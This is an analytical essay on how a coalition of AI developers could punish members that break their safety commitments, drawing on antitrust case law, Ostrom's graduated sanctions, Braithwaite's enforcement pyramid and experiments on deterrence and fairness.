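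Now suppose the accused is a company that the others need to keep in the coalition, so each votes to punish with a probability of only 0.4, a third lower than before. The chance of punishment falls to 32% under majority rule, less than half what it was, and to 1% under unanimity, about an eighth of what it was. Requiring broad agreement therefore magnifies the effect of members' reluctance to punish a powerful company.

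Real board members talk before they vote and meet again afterwards, so their votes aren't independent. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that this could help a group gather the votes it needs to punish a member. Members can also confront a colleague who blocked a punishment. But they can also use these conversations to agree not to punish a powerful member.

Companies can also punish individually, which was the most effective rule in the Utrecht experiment. Without asking the others, any member can refuse joint tests with an offender, or stop sending it information where the agreement allows this. However, every student in the experiment could take 6 points from any other, whereas a small developer that stops talking to Google does it very little harm.

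### The threat to leave

Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, tested what happens when people can leave to avoid a fine. They had 144 students in Brescia play in groups of six. In each round, a player could pay 10 to give the other five a total of 20. In some sessions, an outside controller took 5 from anyone who didn't help, deliberately too little to make helping more profitable.

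| Incentive | Helped, no exit | Helped, exit allowed | Left, exit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 21% | 1% |
| Fine of 5 for not helping | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Bonus of 5 for helping | 32% | 49% | 2% |

The fine worked well when everyone had to play and somewhat less well when players could sit out a round for free, although the difference is only weakly significant. Players who had helped least in the opening rounds tended to sit out most often. Average earnings under the fine fell from 133 to 115 when players could sit out, the same as with neither a fine nor the option to sit out.

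Each helper gave every other player 4, so in a full group with two helpers, even a player who never helped did better by staying and paying the fine of 5 than by sitting out. Bonuses also seemed to keep players in, since hardly anyone left a group that paid its helpers. A coalition can reduce the chance of exit in the same way, by making membership worth more than the penalty. For AI developers, the benefit might be access to information about attacks on their models.

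The controller in Brescia had no reason to spare anyone because it lost nothing when a student left, whereas a coalition that depends on its members' fees does have a reason. But the students could leave without explaining themselves, while a company that quit a safety coalition after a reprimand would face questions from journalists and legislators. The company's threat to leave may therefore be partly a bluff, though the other members have to guess how much.

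### When joint punishment becomes a boycott

US antitrust law can make the legal costs in *K* large. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the two tests that courts apply. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

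A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to stop dealing with another company, or to deal with it only on worse terms. It can fall under either test. A company that proves an unlawful boycott can collect three times its losses.

In 1941, the Supreme Court held that a well-enforced private code was unlawful. The Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress manufacturers, wanted to stop the copying of its members' designs, so its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild inspected shops, ran tribunals with an appeal stage, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. The Court reasoned that even if copying was itself illegal, private companies had no right to band together to suppress it.

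A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect a coalition's rules from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

The Court has since become more tolerant of expulsions. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically (per se) illegal without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete.

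A court would probably apply the gentler test to expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum, since a company can build and sell AI models without belonging to it. That would change if the members also agreed to cut the offender off from cloud computing, which three of them sell. The lesson from Brescia is that a company is less likely to leave after a penalty if it needs the coalition, but that need also makes a court more likely to treat its expulsion as a boycott. Punishment by individual members is legally safer, because US law generally lets a company decide on its own whom it deals with.

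Who decides on a penalty also matters. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an official of the society's boiler-code committee worked for a company that competed with Hydrolevel, a maker of boiler safety devices. He helped arrange a letter from the society suggesting that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used the letter to win customers. The Court held the society itself liable. A panel without competitors on it largely removes this danger and makes a penalty easier to defend under the rule of reason. But section 1 still applies, because the members have agreed with one another to carry out the panel's decisions.

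A statute can change the legal risk a coalition takes when it enforces its rules. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wire connections to two Texas securities dealers, without telling the dealers why. The Court recognised that federal securities law gave the exchange a duty to police its members, which might have protected a fair decision, but held that this duty did not protect a decision made without notice or a hearing.

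Official status alone does not exempt a body from antitrust law if competitors control it. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, had ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court denied the board immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. A law authorising an AI coalition to discipline its members would therefore be legally safer if it also provided for fair hearings and a public supervisor.

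### Whether AI companies need an exemption

In an essay on 12 September 2026, more than two weeks before the White House accord, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

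*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point earlier in the year secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

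The companies disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust waiver. Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since the two together could shield them from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

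Other critics accept the aim but think existing law already allows enough collaboration. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The article also describes a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause concern. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

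The critics are probably right about sharing information on threats. Their case is weaker for agreements on pace, because the 2014 statement doesn't settle questions about output or release dates, as Mondaq points out. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so private plaintiffs can still sue. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, and that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

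The debate has largely ignored punishment. The Senate proposal, from Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Amodei's waiver would cover conversations. Under either, members could tell one another that a company had skipped its tests, but they could still face legal action if they then agreed to penalise it.

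A coalition could reduce the uncertainty by sending its disciplinary procedure to the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter would be more useful than usual now because the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when the newsletter essay *The "Safety" Cartel* appeared in 2026.

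### Making it harder to spare a member

The simplest remedy is recusal, in which the accused company and any member with a stake in the outcome step aside. At the Frontier Model Forum, this would leave almost no one to decide a case. If OpenAI were accused, Anthropic, Google and Meta would step aside as rivals. Microsoft would also have to step aside because it owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. Only Amazon would remain, and it holds a large stake in Anthropic. Recusal might work in a coalition of sixteen companies, but a coalition of six has to give the decision to outsiders.

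Outsiders on an independent panel lose nothing if a large member leaves, so they can judge a breach without weighing that loss. The coalition would still be hurt by the departure and may try to prevent it, for example by replacing the panel or ignoring its decisions. Fixed terms and several years of funding paid in advance would make this harder. The AI industry may soon have a place to try such a panel, since Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* cites a report that the three companies are working on an industry standards body.

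A panel that records its reasons should also publish them, so that outsiders can check for favouritism. Publishing them is fairly safe legally if nobody is obliged to act on them. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the American Academy of Ophthalmology, which had publicly called a type of eye surgery experimental, because the Academy had not stopped anyone from performing it. But some reasons would reveal how to attack a model, and company lawyers can now cite the consumers' lawsuit as another reason to say as little as possible in public.

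One advantage of fixing a penalty scale in advance is that members agree to it before they know who will break the rules. It also stops them haggling over the size of a penalty, though they may then haggle over how serious the breach was. A flat fine burdens a start-up far more than it burdens Google, but setting fines as a share of revenue would correct this.

None of this prevents a large member from leaving when it is penalized. A coalition could collect a deposit from each member when it joins, and keep the deposit if the member quits rather than accept a penalty. But the deposit would have to be enormous to matter to the largest companies, and they are the members best able to refuse to pay it.

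## How graduated sanctions work

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the breach. The idea owes much to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people share forests, fisheries and irrigation systems without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared shared resources that had lasted for generations with others that had collapsed. She found no specific rule that set the successes apart, but she identified eight broader regularities, which she called design principles. One is that people who break the rules tend to receive graduated sanctions from other users, or from officials who answer to those users.

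This puzzled her, she recalls in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009). She had spent 15 years studying police work, and economists who wrote about crime stressed that a penalty must be severe enough to outweigh the gain from the offence, even if the police catch few offenders. Many of the communities she studied started with a penalty far too small to do that.

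Ostrom concluded that the first sanction works mostly by giving people information. The offender and everyone else learn that somebody noticed the breach. This matters because many people will follow a burdensome rule only as long as they believe others are following it too. If a breach passes without comment, a few of them may stop, which may lead others to stop as well. A light penalty also allows for honest mistakes, since it shows the offender that the group still trusts them.

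In the testing example, a company gains 7 by skipping its tests. Suppose the full penalty is 20. If the company thinks the chance of punishment is one in five, it expects to lose only 4, so it skips the tests. If a letter about its first breach then persuades it that the chance is one in two, it expects to lose 10 and goes back to testing, even though the letter carried no penalty.

Ostrom saw a mild sanction in a Nepalese village in the 1990s, a cow held in a pen that her colleagues called a "cow jail". If three adult members of the irrigation system agreed that a farmer had broken the irrigation rules after a verbal warning, they could take one of the farmer's cows. The village council gave out the cow's milk, and all the neighbours knew whose cow it was. The farmer paid a modest fee to get it back. In a Guatemalan forest community, offenders did extra work in the tree nursery or lost some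 of their access to firewood, and the worst breaches could lead to a special meeting at the church.

The broader evidence for the design principles is favourable but doesn't isolate the effect of graduated sanctions. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom reports that a graduate student, Michael Cox, had coded 33 papers that tested the principles. He rated 24 as moderately or highly supportive of all eight principles taken together, and five as negative. Successful communities also tend to follow several of the principles at once. Of two similar forests in Nepal, the one that was growing back had graduated sanctions, but its users also made their own rules and had better ways to settle disputes.

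### Tests in the laboratory and the archives

Van Klingeren and Buskens (2023, *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*) ran a laboratory experiment in which players drew on a shared resource that they could exhaust. They compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, which depend on how often the offender has broken the rules before. They also compared groups that chose their type of sanction with groups that had it imposed on them.

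In the experiment, graduated sanctions did better than strict ones in the long term. This makes sense because a graduated scale punishes a first breach lightly and becomes severe only with repeated breaches. A coalition that judged its graduated sanctions after a few months might therefore abandon them too early. The experiment only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when the group has chosen them, so AI companies might not respect a penalty scale just because they wrote it.

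*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some with records spanning more than six hundred years. Graduated sanctions were rare, at 7% in the Dutch commons, 1% in the Spanish and zero in the English. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules named any sanction. De Moor and colleagues concluded that graduated sanctions did not play an important role.

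This weakens the claim that a shared resource needs a written scale of penalties to survive, but it is weaker evidence on whether such scales help, because the researchers chose commons that had lasted and had no failures to compare them with. They also studied only formal rules, so they would have missed unrecorded warnings between neighbours. Ostrom cites a study of Japanese irrigation systems that had no official scale of penalties but mostly used one in practice. An unwritten scale can work among villagers who all know one another, but outsiders need a written one to check whether an AI coalition treats its members alike.

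The graduated penalties that Dutch commoners did write down were short and precise. In 1617, the rules of Coevorden fined anyone who put unbranded animals on the common one daalder (a silver coin). An owner who still hadn't branded them eight days after a further warning owed another daalder, and the third time lost the animals. De Moor and colleagues found that Coevorden used graduated penalties most often of all the Dutch commons, and that many of these penalties dealt with urgent problems such as unburied carcasses and broken fences.

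English commoners had less say in their rules than Dutch and Spanish commoners did, because manorial courts controlled the rules, and 79% of the English rules carried a sanction. De Moor and colleagues suggest that Dutch and Spanish commoners needed fewer sanctions because they had helped make the rules and felt more responsible for them. Three countries are too few to establish this, since they differed in many other ways.

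### The enforcement pyramid

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, arrived at a similar scale for governments that regulate companies. His enforcement pyramid, described in the October 1989 seminar paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, became the best-known part of *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). The regulator starts with persuasion, at the wide base. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. Next it shuts the plant or suspends the company's licence, and at the top it revokes the licence. The width of each layer shows how much of the regulator's activity takes place there.

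Ostrom's sanctions become more severe mainly as breaches become more serious or are repeated, whereas Braithwaite's become more severe as a company refuses to cooperate. He assumed that companies have mixed motives, and that the same executive may want to obey the law one day and maximize profit the next. Some companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes alienates companies that meant to comply and teaches an industry to look for loopholes. Punishment also uses up resources, and a very punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines". Braithwaite thought persuasion especially important where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI.

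The pyramid extends tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until a company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. Braithwaite added the intermediate steps because a regulator with a single drastic penalty can rarely use it. His example is a broadcasting agency that can only take a television station off the air. Stations know the agency won't do this for ordinary offences.

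In the testing example, suppose a company would lose 200 if it were expelled, but sees only a one-in-fifty chance that the coalition would expel it. Its expected loss is 4, which is less than the 7 it gains by cheating, so the threat doesn't deter it. If the company would instead lose 20 from a suspension and sees a one-in-two chance of being suspended, its expected loss is 10, which is enough to deter it even though the penalty is milder.

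Braithwaite still wanted a severe penalty at the top of the scale of sanctions. In a survey of 96 Australian regulators, he and his colleagues had found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including a central bank that could take over other banks. He called them Benign Big Guns, and speculated that the harsher an agency's last resort, the more it can settle by talking. The survey could not show whether these agencies achieved better compliance, and an agency may also leave its powers unused because the industry has too much influence over it.

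*Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) states that soft measures work so long as the regulator is able and willing to escalate to a severe response. A coalition of AI companies cannot revoke a licence, so its most severe options are to expel a member or hand its evidence to a regulator that can punish the member.

Governments could supply the harshest sanctions, which coalitions lack. Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, in which the state begins with self-regulation and moves to stricter forms if companies abuse it. That threat would give a coalition's members a shared interest in punishing any member whose conduct might lead to stricter regulation for all of them. American companies had little reason to fear such regulation in September 2026, when President Trump told AI firms to police themselves.

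### A ladder for a safety coalition

The following ladder adapts these ideas to a coalition whose members have promised to test their models before release. It is an illustration, and the time limits are invented.

| Rung | Trigger | Evidence needed | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | A sign that the member missed a requirement | One credible source, such as a tip or a gap in a report | A full answer within two weeks |
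| Deadline for repair | An admitted lapse, or no adequate answer | Documents that show which requirement the member missed | Proof of repair by the deadline |
| Public notice | A missed deadline, or a second breach within three years | A written finding that addresses the member's reply | Repair, which the coalition announces as prominently as the breach |
| Outside audit at the member's cost | A third breach within three years, or a false report | The earlier findings, or proof that the report was false | An audit that finds no open breaches |
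| Suspension | Refusal of the audit, or failure to fix what it finds | The auditor's report and a hearing before an independent panel | Repair that the auditor confirms, then six months without a breach |
| Expulsion or referral to a regulator | A deliberate breach during suspension, or continued refusal to repair | Strong proof before the panel, with a right of appeal | A new application after two years, with a fresh audit |

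Heavier penalties require stronger evidence because mistakes do more harm. An innocent company might spend an afternoon answering a private query, but it may lose customers if the coalition wrongly expels it. Even a private query must set a deadline and leave a record, or companies will ignore it. Braithwaite (2018) similarly remarks that most criminal offenders would rather forget the matter than repair the harm.

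A public notice can serve as a sanction that costs the coalition little and that everyone can see. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), notes that penalties can also be purely symbolic, such as an apology. An apology might hurt an AI developer with government customers more than a modest fine would.

An outside audit costs the member money and also makes its next breach easier to find. In the earlier example, cheating was worthwhile for the secretive company because only 10% of its breaches were found. It would no longer be worthwhile if an audit raised that share to 60%, the open company's level. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) makes a related argument about corporate crime, that policymakers should weigh spending on detection, warnings and repair alongside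 prosecution instead of simply maximizing punishment.

Suspension should take away things the member values without making its models more dangerous. The coalition could withdraw the member's vote, board seat and right to advertise its membership, but continue to warn it about urgent threats. If the coalition stopped sharing newly discovered jailbreaks, it would put people at risk, including the suspended company's users.

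According to FAO, a punished company weighs the value of staying in the group against the income it could earn outside it. A chance to regain good standing makes staying more valuable. It also gives a company with several findings against it a reason to repair the damage, which it would not have if expulsion were certain.

### Mistaken findings and cheap breaches

Graduated sanctions protect innocent members from review errors. Suppose each review of an innocent member has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, and each member goes through ten independent reviews. Under a one-strike rule, an innocent member stays only if all ten reviews clear it. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the member has about a 65% chance of being expelled. A coalition of six innocent companies would expel about four of them on average.

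Under a three-strike rule, the coalition expels the innocent member only after three false findings. The chance of no false finding is 35%, of exactly one 39%, and of exactly two 19%. That leaves a 7% chance of expulsion.

The drawback is that a deliberate violator can commit two breaches with only light penalties, and probably more, because the coalition won't detect them all. If it detects half of them, a company can commit four on average before it has two findings against it. In the testing example, those four breaches are worth 28. The company can then comply and avoid expulsion, and if findings lapse after three years, it can start violating again.

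Those breaches do raise a company's later risk of expulsion. After two strikes, it has no protection left against errors, so over its next ten reviews it faces the same 65% chance of expulsion as under the one-strike rule, even if it never cheats again. A company that plans ahead would take that risk into account. To deter one that doesn't, the coalition can skip the lower rungs for breaches proven to be deliberate, though intent is hard to prove without internal documents or a witness.

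A coalition can sometimes require better evidence for each strike instead of allowing more strikes. If two independent reviewers had to agree before a finding counted, the false-positive rate would fall from 10% to 1%, and a one-strike rule would expel an innocent member about 10% of the time over ten reviews. But the coalition would pay for twice as many reviews and miss more real breaches. If each reviewer spots 80% of breaches, the two would agree on only 64% of them.

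All these figures hold only if one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. That is doubtful when the error comes from ambiguous wording, which caused much of the disagreement between the researchers who scored the White House commitments. A reviewer who misreads a clause once may misread it every year. In the extreme case, where a reviewer who is wrong once is wrong all ten times, an innocent member faces a 10% chance of expulsion under either rule. A company that disputes a finding therefore needs a ruling on what the clause means before a second review repeats the error.

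### Where a ladder breaks down

Graduated sanctions rely on the group being able to recover from a violation. An irrigation system can usually survive one farmer who takes too much water. But no later penalty can recover model weights stolen from a company that failed to protect them, or recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it.

A coalition can list in advance the breaches that start high on the ladder, such as releasing a model that failed a required test of whether it helps users make biological weapons. It can also ask a company to delay a release for two weeks if there is a credible sign of serious danger, while the panel examines the evidence. This emergency hold is separate from a penalty and needs less proof, because it ends if the panel finds nothing wrong. The coalition can't force anyone to comply, so where harm would be irreversible, requiring proof of testing before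 the release makes more sense than punishing a missing test afterwards.

Graduated sanctions also fail if members don't believe the harshest one will be used. The Frontier Model Forum could hardly expel Google without damaging itself, much as Braithwaite's broadcasting agency could hardly close a television station. If members think escalation will stop at a public notice, a company that can live with bad publicity has nothing further to fear. A coalition can make the harsher sanctions more believable by regularly using the moderate ones and by making suspension automatic when a member refuses an audit. Members could still vote to abolish an automatic rule, but they would have to do so openly and for everyone.

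### Leniency by rule and leniency by favour

Each added level of sanction also gives a coalition another way to hide favouritism. If two companies miss the same test and only one gets a public notice, the coalition can say that the other had a more cooperative attitude. The theory behind the pyramid allows for this discretion. On his website, Braithwaite describes responsive regulation as a "deliberative and flexible" choice among strategies, and treats flexibility and listening as more fundamental than the pyramid. That flexibility helps a regulator deal sensibly with a company that is trying to comply, but it also helps a coalition spare a member it needs to keep. As a safeguard, Braithwaite proposes involving a third party, such as a public-interest group, because he expects that money will otherwise corrupt dealings between regulators and business.

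A coalition can write leniency into its rules in advance, making it available to any member that meets a stated condition. For example, a company that reports its own lapse within ten days might start with a sanction one step milder. A coalition can also grant leniency to a particular member after it knows who broke the rule, for a reason that may never apply to anyone else. If it spares a large company for its "constructive engagement", it should be able to say what a small company would have to do to earn the same treatment.

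Leniency can be unfair even when it is written into the rules. In the Spanish commons that De Moor and colleagues studied, 27% of sanctions varied with the circumstances of the offence or the status of the offender. A higher fine for offences at night depends on what the offender did, but a lower fine for people of higher standing would be selective sanctioning, even if everyone could read it in the rules. In 1704, the Dutch common of Raalterwoold instead set higher fines for its officials. It fined anyone who grazed sheep or cut turf on protected marshland 2 gold guilders, and fined sworn officials who failed to report an offence four times as much. The officials had accepted a duty to report, which gave a reason for the higher fine. An AI coalition could likewise hold companies with a seat on its board to a stricter standard.

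Panels need some discretion because no rulebook anticipates every case. A coalition could let its panel raise or lower a sanction by one level, provided the panel records the reason. It could then give the file to a second panel with the company's name removed and see whether that panel picks the same level. In a coalition of six, the second panel could often identify the company from the facts.

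Outsiders can also check for favouritism by comparing the first sanctions imposed in similar cases. Suppose three large and three small members each commit the same breach once, and the coalition sends the large ones private queries and the small ones public notices. If it had chosen the three recipients of public notices at random, this split would occur one time in twenty. With one large and one small offender, the equivalent split would occur half the time, so in a small coalition it could take years to distinguish favouritism from chance.

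## How uneven enforcement changes compliance and credibility

Uneven enforcement changes what each member stands to lose by cheating. A company that expects the coalition to spare it can cheat long before there are enough cases to show a pattern of favouritism. Uneven enforcement can also make members feel badly treated and cooperate less, and it gives observers a reason to doubt that the coalition is serious.

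The effect on deterrence is the easiest to calculate. A member complies when

*g* < *d* × *q* × *S*

where *g* is its gain from a breach, *S* is the penalty, and *d* and *q* are, as before, the chances of discovery and of punishment once discovered. All the worked numbers here are illustrations, not estimates for any real coalition.

In a hypothetical coalition of ten members, each would gain 10 from a breach, half of all breaches are discovered, and the penalty is 30. If the coalition punishes 76% of the breaches it discovers, regardless of who commits them, each member expects to lose 0.5 × 0.76 × 30 = 11.4 from a breach, so all ten comply. If it instead punishes its eight small members 90% of the time and its two large members 20% of the time, the average is still 76%, but a small member expects to lose 13.5 and a large one only 3, so the two large members cheat.

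The extra severity towards the small members achieves nothing, because they would have complied if their expected loss were just above 10. An annual report that gave only the average punishment rate would not show the difference between the two policies.

The small members may not comply either. The example assumes that a breach is always worth 10, but a company that finishes its tests while its largest rivals skip theirs may lose customers by releasing later. If that raises the value of a breach to 14, a small member gains more by cheating than the 13.5 it expects to lose, and all ten members cheat.

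Members can only guess at *d* and *q*, and they act on their guesses. Tyler (2025) argues in *Perceptual Deterrence* that people respond to how likely they think they are to be caught and punished. In a field experiment reported in *Salience of Law Enforcement*, Dur and Vollaard (2018) had officers put brightly coloured warning labels on illegally dumped rubbish bags at 56 randomly chosen places in a mid-sized city. The labels mainly made existing enforcement easier to see, and dumping fell substantially. A coalition that warns its members in private loses this effect.

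Vagueness about the size of a penalty may do less harm. *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, a laboratory study of lying, found that telling people only the minimum of a range of possible fines deterred lying better than telling them everything. But everyone in the study faced the same uncertainty, whereas a large company that expects leniency is fairly sure how it will be treated.

### When targeting deters more members

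Uniform enforcement doesn't always deter the most cheating. Suppose the coalition of ten can manage an average *q* of only 0.5. If it treats everyone alike, each member expects to lose 7.5 by cheating, and all ten cheat. If it instead punishes breaches by five members 90% of the time and breaches by the other five 10% of the time, the first five expect to lose 13.5 by cheating, so they comply. It could get seven members to comply by punishing their breaches 70% of the time and almost never punishing the other three.

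This works because *q* has to pass two-thirds before it changes anyone's decision. A coalition that spreads a small effort evenly leaves every member below that point. In the earlier example, however, the average was 0.76, enough to deter everyone if spread evenly, so the coalition couldn't use scarce resources as an excuse for sparing its two large members.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, make the same point with 100 citizens, half of whom would commit a crime unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain of being caught, and 50 people commit crimes. If they instead announce that they will check only the 50 citizens with brown eyes, none of those citizens commits a crime. Eye colour has nothing to do with honesty, so 25 of the 50 blue-eyed citizens still do.

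If each extra check deters fewer people than the one before, the police should check everyone equally. If extra checks deter more and more people over some range, it can be better to divide the population and check one group harder. The police never need more than two groups. For this to work, they must tell people which group they are in, and people must not be able to switch groups easily.

Eeckhout and colleagues applied the theory to speed controls in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced controls on particular stretches of motorway, rotating them on a schedule set at least a month ahead. A driver on an announced stretch had roughly a 25% chance of passing the radar, since it typically ran for three hours of a six-hour window and covered one of two directions. On days without an announcement, the chance on one of the motorways was about 1% to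 2%.

In the raw counts, the effect appears modest for such a large difference in risk. Police ticketed about 2.9% of the vehicles they monitored under announced controls and 3.5% under unannounced ones, though the rate was higher under announced controls in the first half of 2003. These figures aren't adjusted for the road or the time of day. Eeckhout and colleagues concluded from their fuller analysis that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to the cost of that enforcement.

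Targeting may also be needed only temporarily. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) shows how concentrated enforcement can tip a group from widespread cheating into widespread compliance. Suppose the panel of the same ten-member coalition can handle three cases a year. If all ten members cheat, five breaches are detected and the panel punishes three. A detected breach then has a 60% chance of being punished, each member expects to lose 9, and all ten keep cheating.

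The panel then announces that it will always hear cases against two named members first. Those two now expect to lose 15 if they breach, so they comply. The other eight commit four known breaches, and the panel can punish three of them. Their expected loss rises to 11.25, so they comply too. The panel ends up with no cases, though its capacity hasn't changed. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, calls this "dynamic concentration", in which the authority focuses on some offenders until they behave, then uses the freed capacity to deal with others.

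The coalition would do best to name its largest members first. If they comply, their rivals lose less business by complying too. Outsiders are also most likely to suspect the coalition of sparing its large members. But losing them would hurt the coalition most, which is why coalitions become selective about enforcement.

### The case against crackdowns

A more realistic experiment gives less support to concentrated enforcement. In *The Efficiency of Crackdowns*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2017) recruited public transport passengers in Lyon and had them decide, over many rounds, whether to buy a ticket for an imaginary journey. Irregular inspections spread over time reduced fare-dodging more than inspections bunched into a short period. A long crackdown reduced cheating while it lasted, but cheating then rose above its level before the crackdown. Announcing inspections in advance increased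 cheating in the rounds without inspections.

The effects of crackdowns on real roads can fade quickly too. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes a campaign in San Francisco after which speeds began to climb within a week and the effect was undetectable by the following month. Fresno, California, increased its traffic patrol officers from 20 to 84 and more than tripled its citations over two years. Crashes, injuries and deaths fell there compared with a county that slightly reduced enforcement. Other things may have differed between the two places, but sustained enforcement looks more promising than a short crackdown.

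The theory of tipping and the Lyon results differ on what happens when enforcement pressure eases. In Kleiman and Kilmer's model, members keep complying because the freed enforcement capacity could still be used against them. In Lyon, the inspections ended and nothing replaced them. A coalition that names two members for special attention must therefore still be able to punish them after it turns to the others.

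Sophisticated companies can also study the pattern of enforcement and work around it. Cato Institute (2022) warns that the immediate effects of enforcement can mislead, because the people and companies it targets need time to find loopholes. When they can hide their conduct, random audits work better than predictable ones, but only if they are frequent enough. If a coalition of ten draws five names by lot and keeps them secret, every member sees the same average chance of punishment (*q* = 0.5), and all ten still cheat. A coalition should therefore keep its audits unpredictable if it can run enough of them to deter everyone, and consider announcing its targets only if it can't.

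Announcing which companies won't be audited for a period is especially risky in AI, where one release during that time could do lasting harm. A company that knows it won't be audited until next year may also bring a risky release forward. Belgian police reduced this problem by keeping one radar machine in reserve for unannounced speed checks.

Past conduct is a fairer basis for a coalition's targeting than an arbitrary trait such as eye colour. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a scheme that moved participants into a stricter inspection group after bad results and out of it after good ones. Avoiding the stricter group becomes an added reason to comply, so an authority may get good compliance from few inspections. In the laboratory, participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the theory predicted.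 Osofsky, in *Concentrated Enforcement in a Best-Case Tax Enforcement Regime*, likewise argues for concentrating scarce resources within parts of the tax system where compliance is low.

Most of this literature concerns whom to inspect, and it doesn't recommend letting known offenders off. In the formula, a high *d* and a high *q* deter equally well, but a coalition can defend unequal inspection much more easily than unequal punishment. It could audit half its members intensively this year, chosen by lot or by their records, and still give the same penalty to anyone it catches. That fits the definition of consistent enforcement because the coalition treats similar breaches alike once it knows about them. The theory of crackdowns doesn't support the opposite policy of inspecting everyone equally and then dropping the cases against the largest members.

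### Experiments on unfair punishment

Deterrence alone can't explain how people respond to uneven punishment. *Procedural justice in punishment systems* (van Prooijen, Gallucci and Toeset, 2008) reports two experiments with a group-based trust game. In some groups, any member who failed to cooperate would face punishment, while in others only some members would. People cooperated less under the inconsistent system than under either the consistent one or no punishment at all.

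Van Prooijen and colleagues found that people cooperated less when punishment threatened only some members than when there was no punishment. If only deterrence mattered, cooperation should have been at least as high, because the penalty should still deter the members it threatens. A weaker sense of belonging accounted statistically for the drop. They concluded that an unfair system makes people feel marginal to the group, and that they contribute less to it as a result.

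People may also cooperate less because they expect less cooperation from others. *Procedural fairness facilitates cooperative behavior by enhancing cooperative expectations* (Sun, Molenmaker and colleagues, 2022) found that people who had experienced a fair procedure cooperated more in a later game of chicken, in which both players lose badly if neither gives way. They also expected more cooperation from their opponent, even when that opponent had played no part in the fair procedure. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. A coalition can change expectations by showing its members that others comply, which is probably easier than making them feel that they belong.

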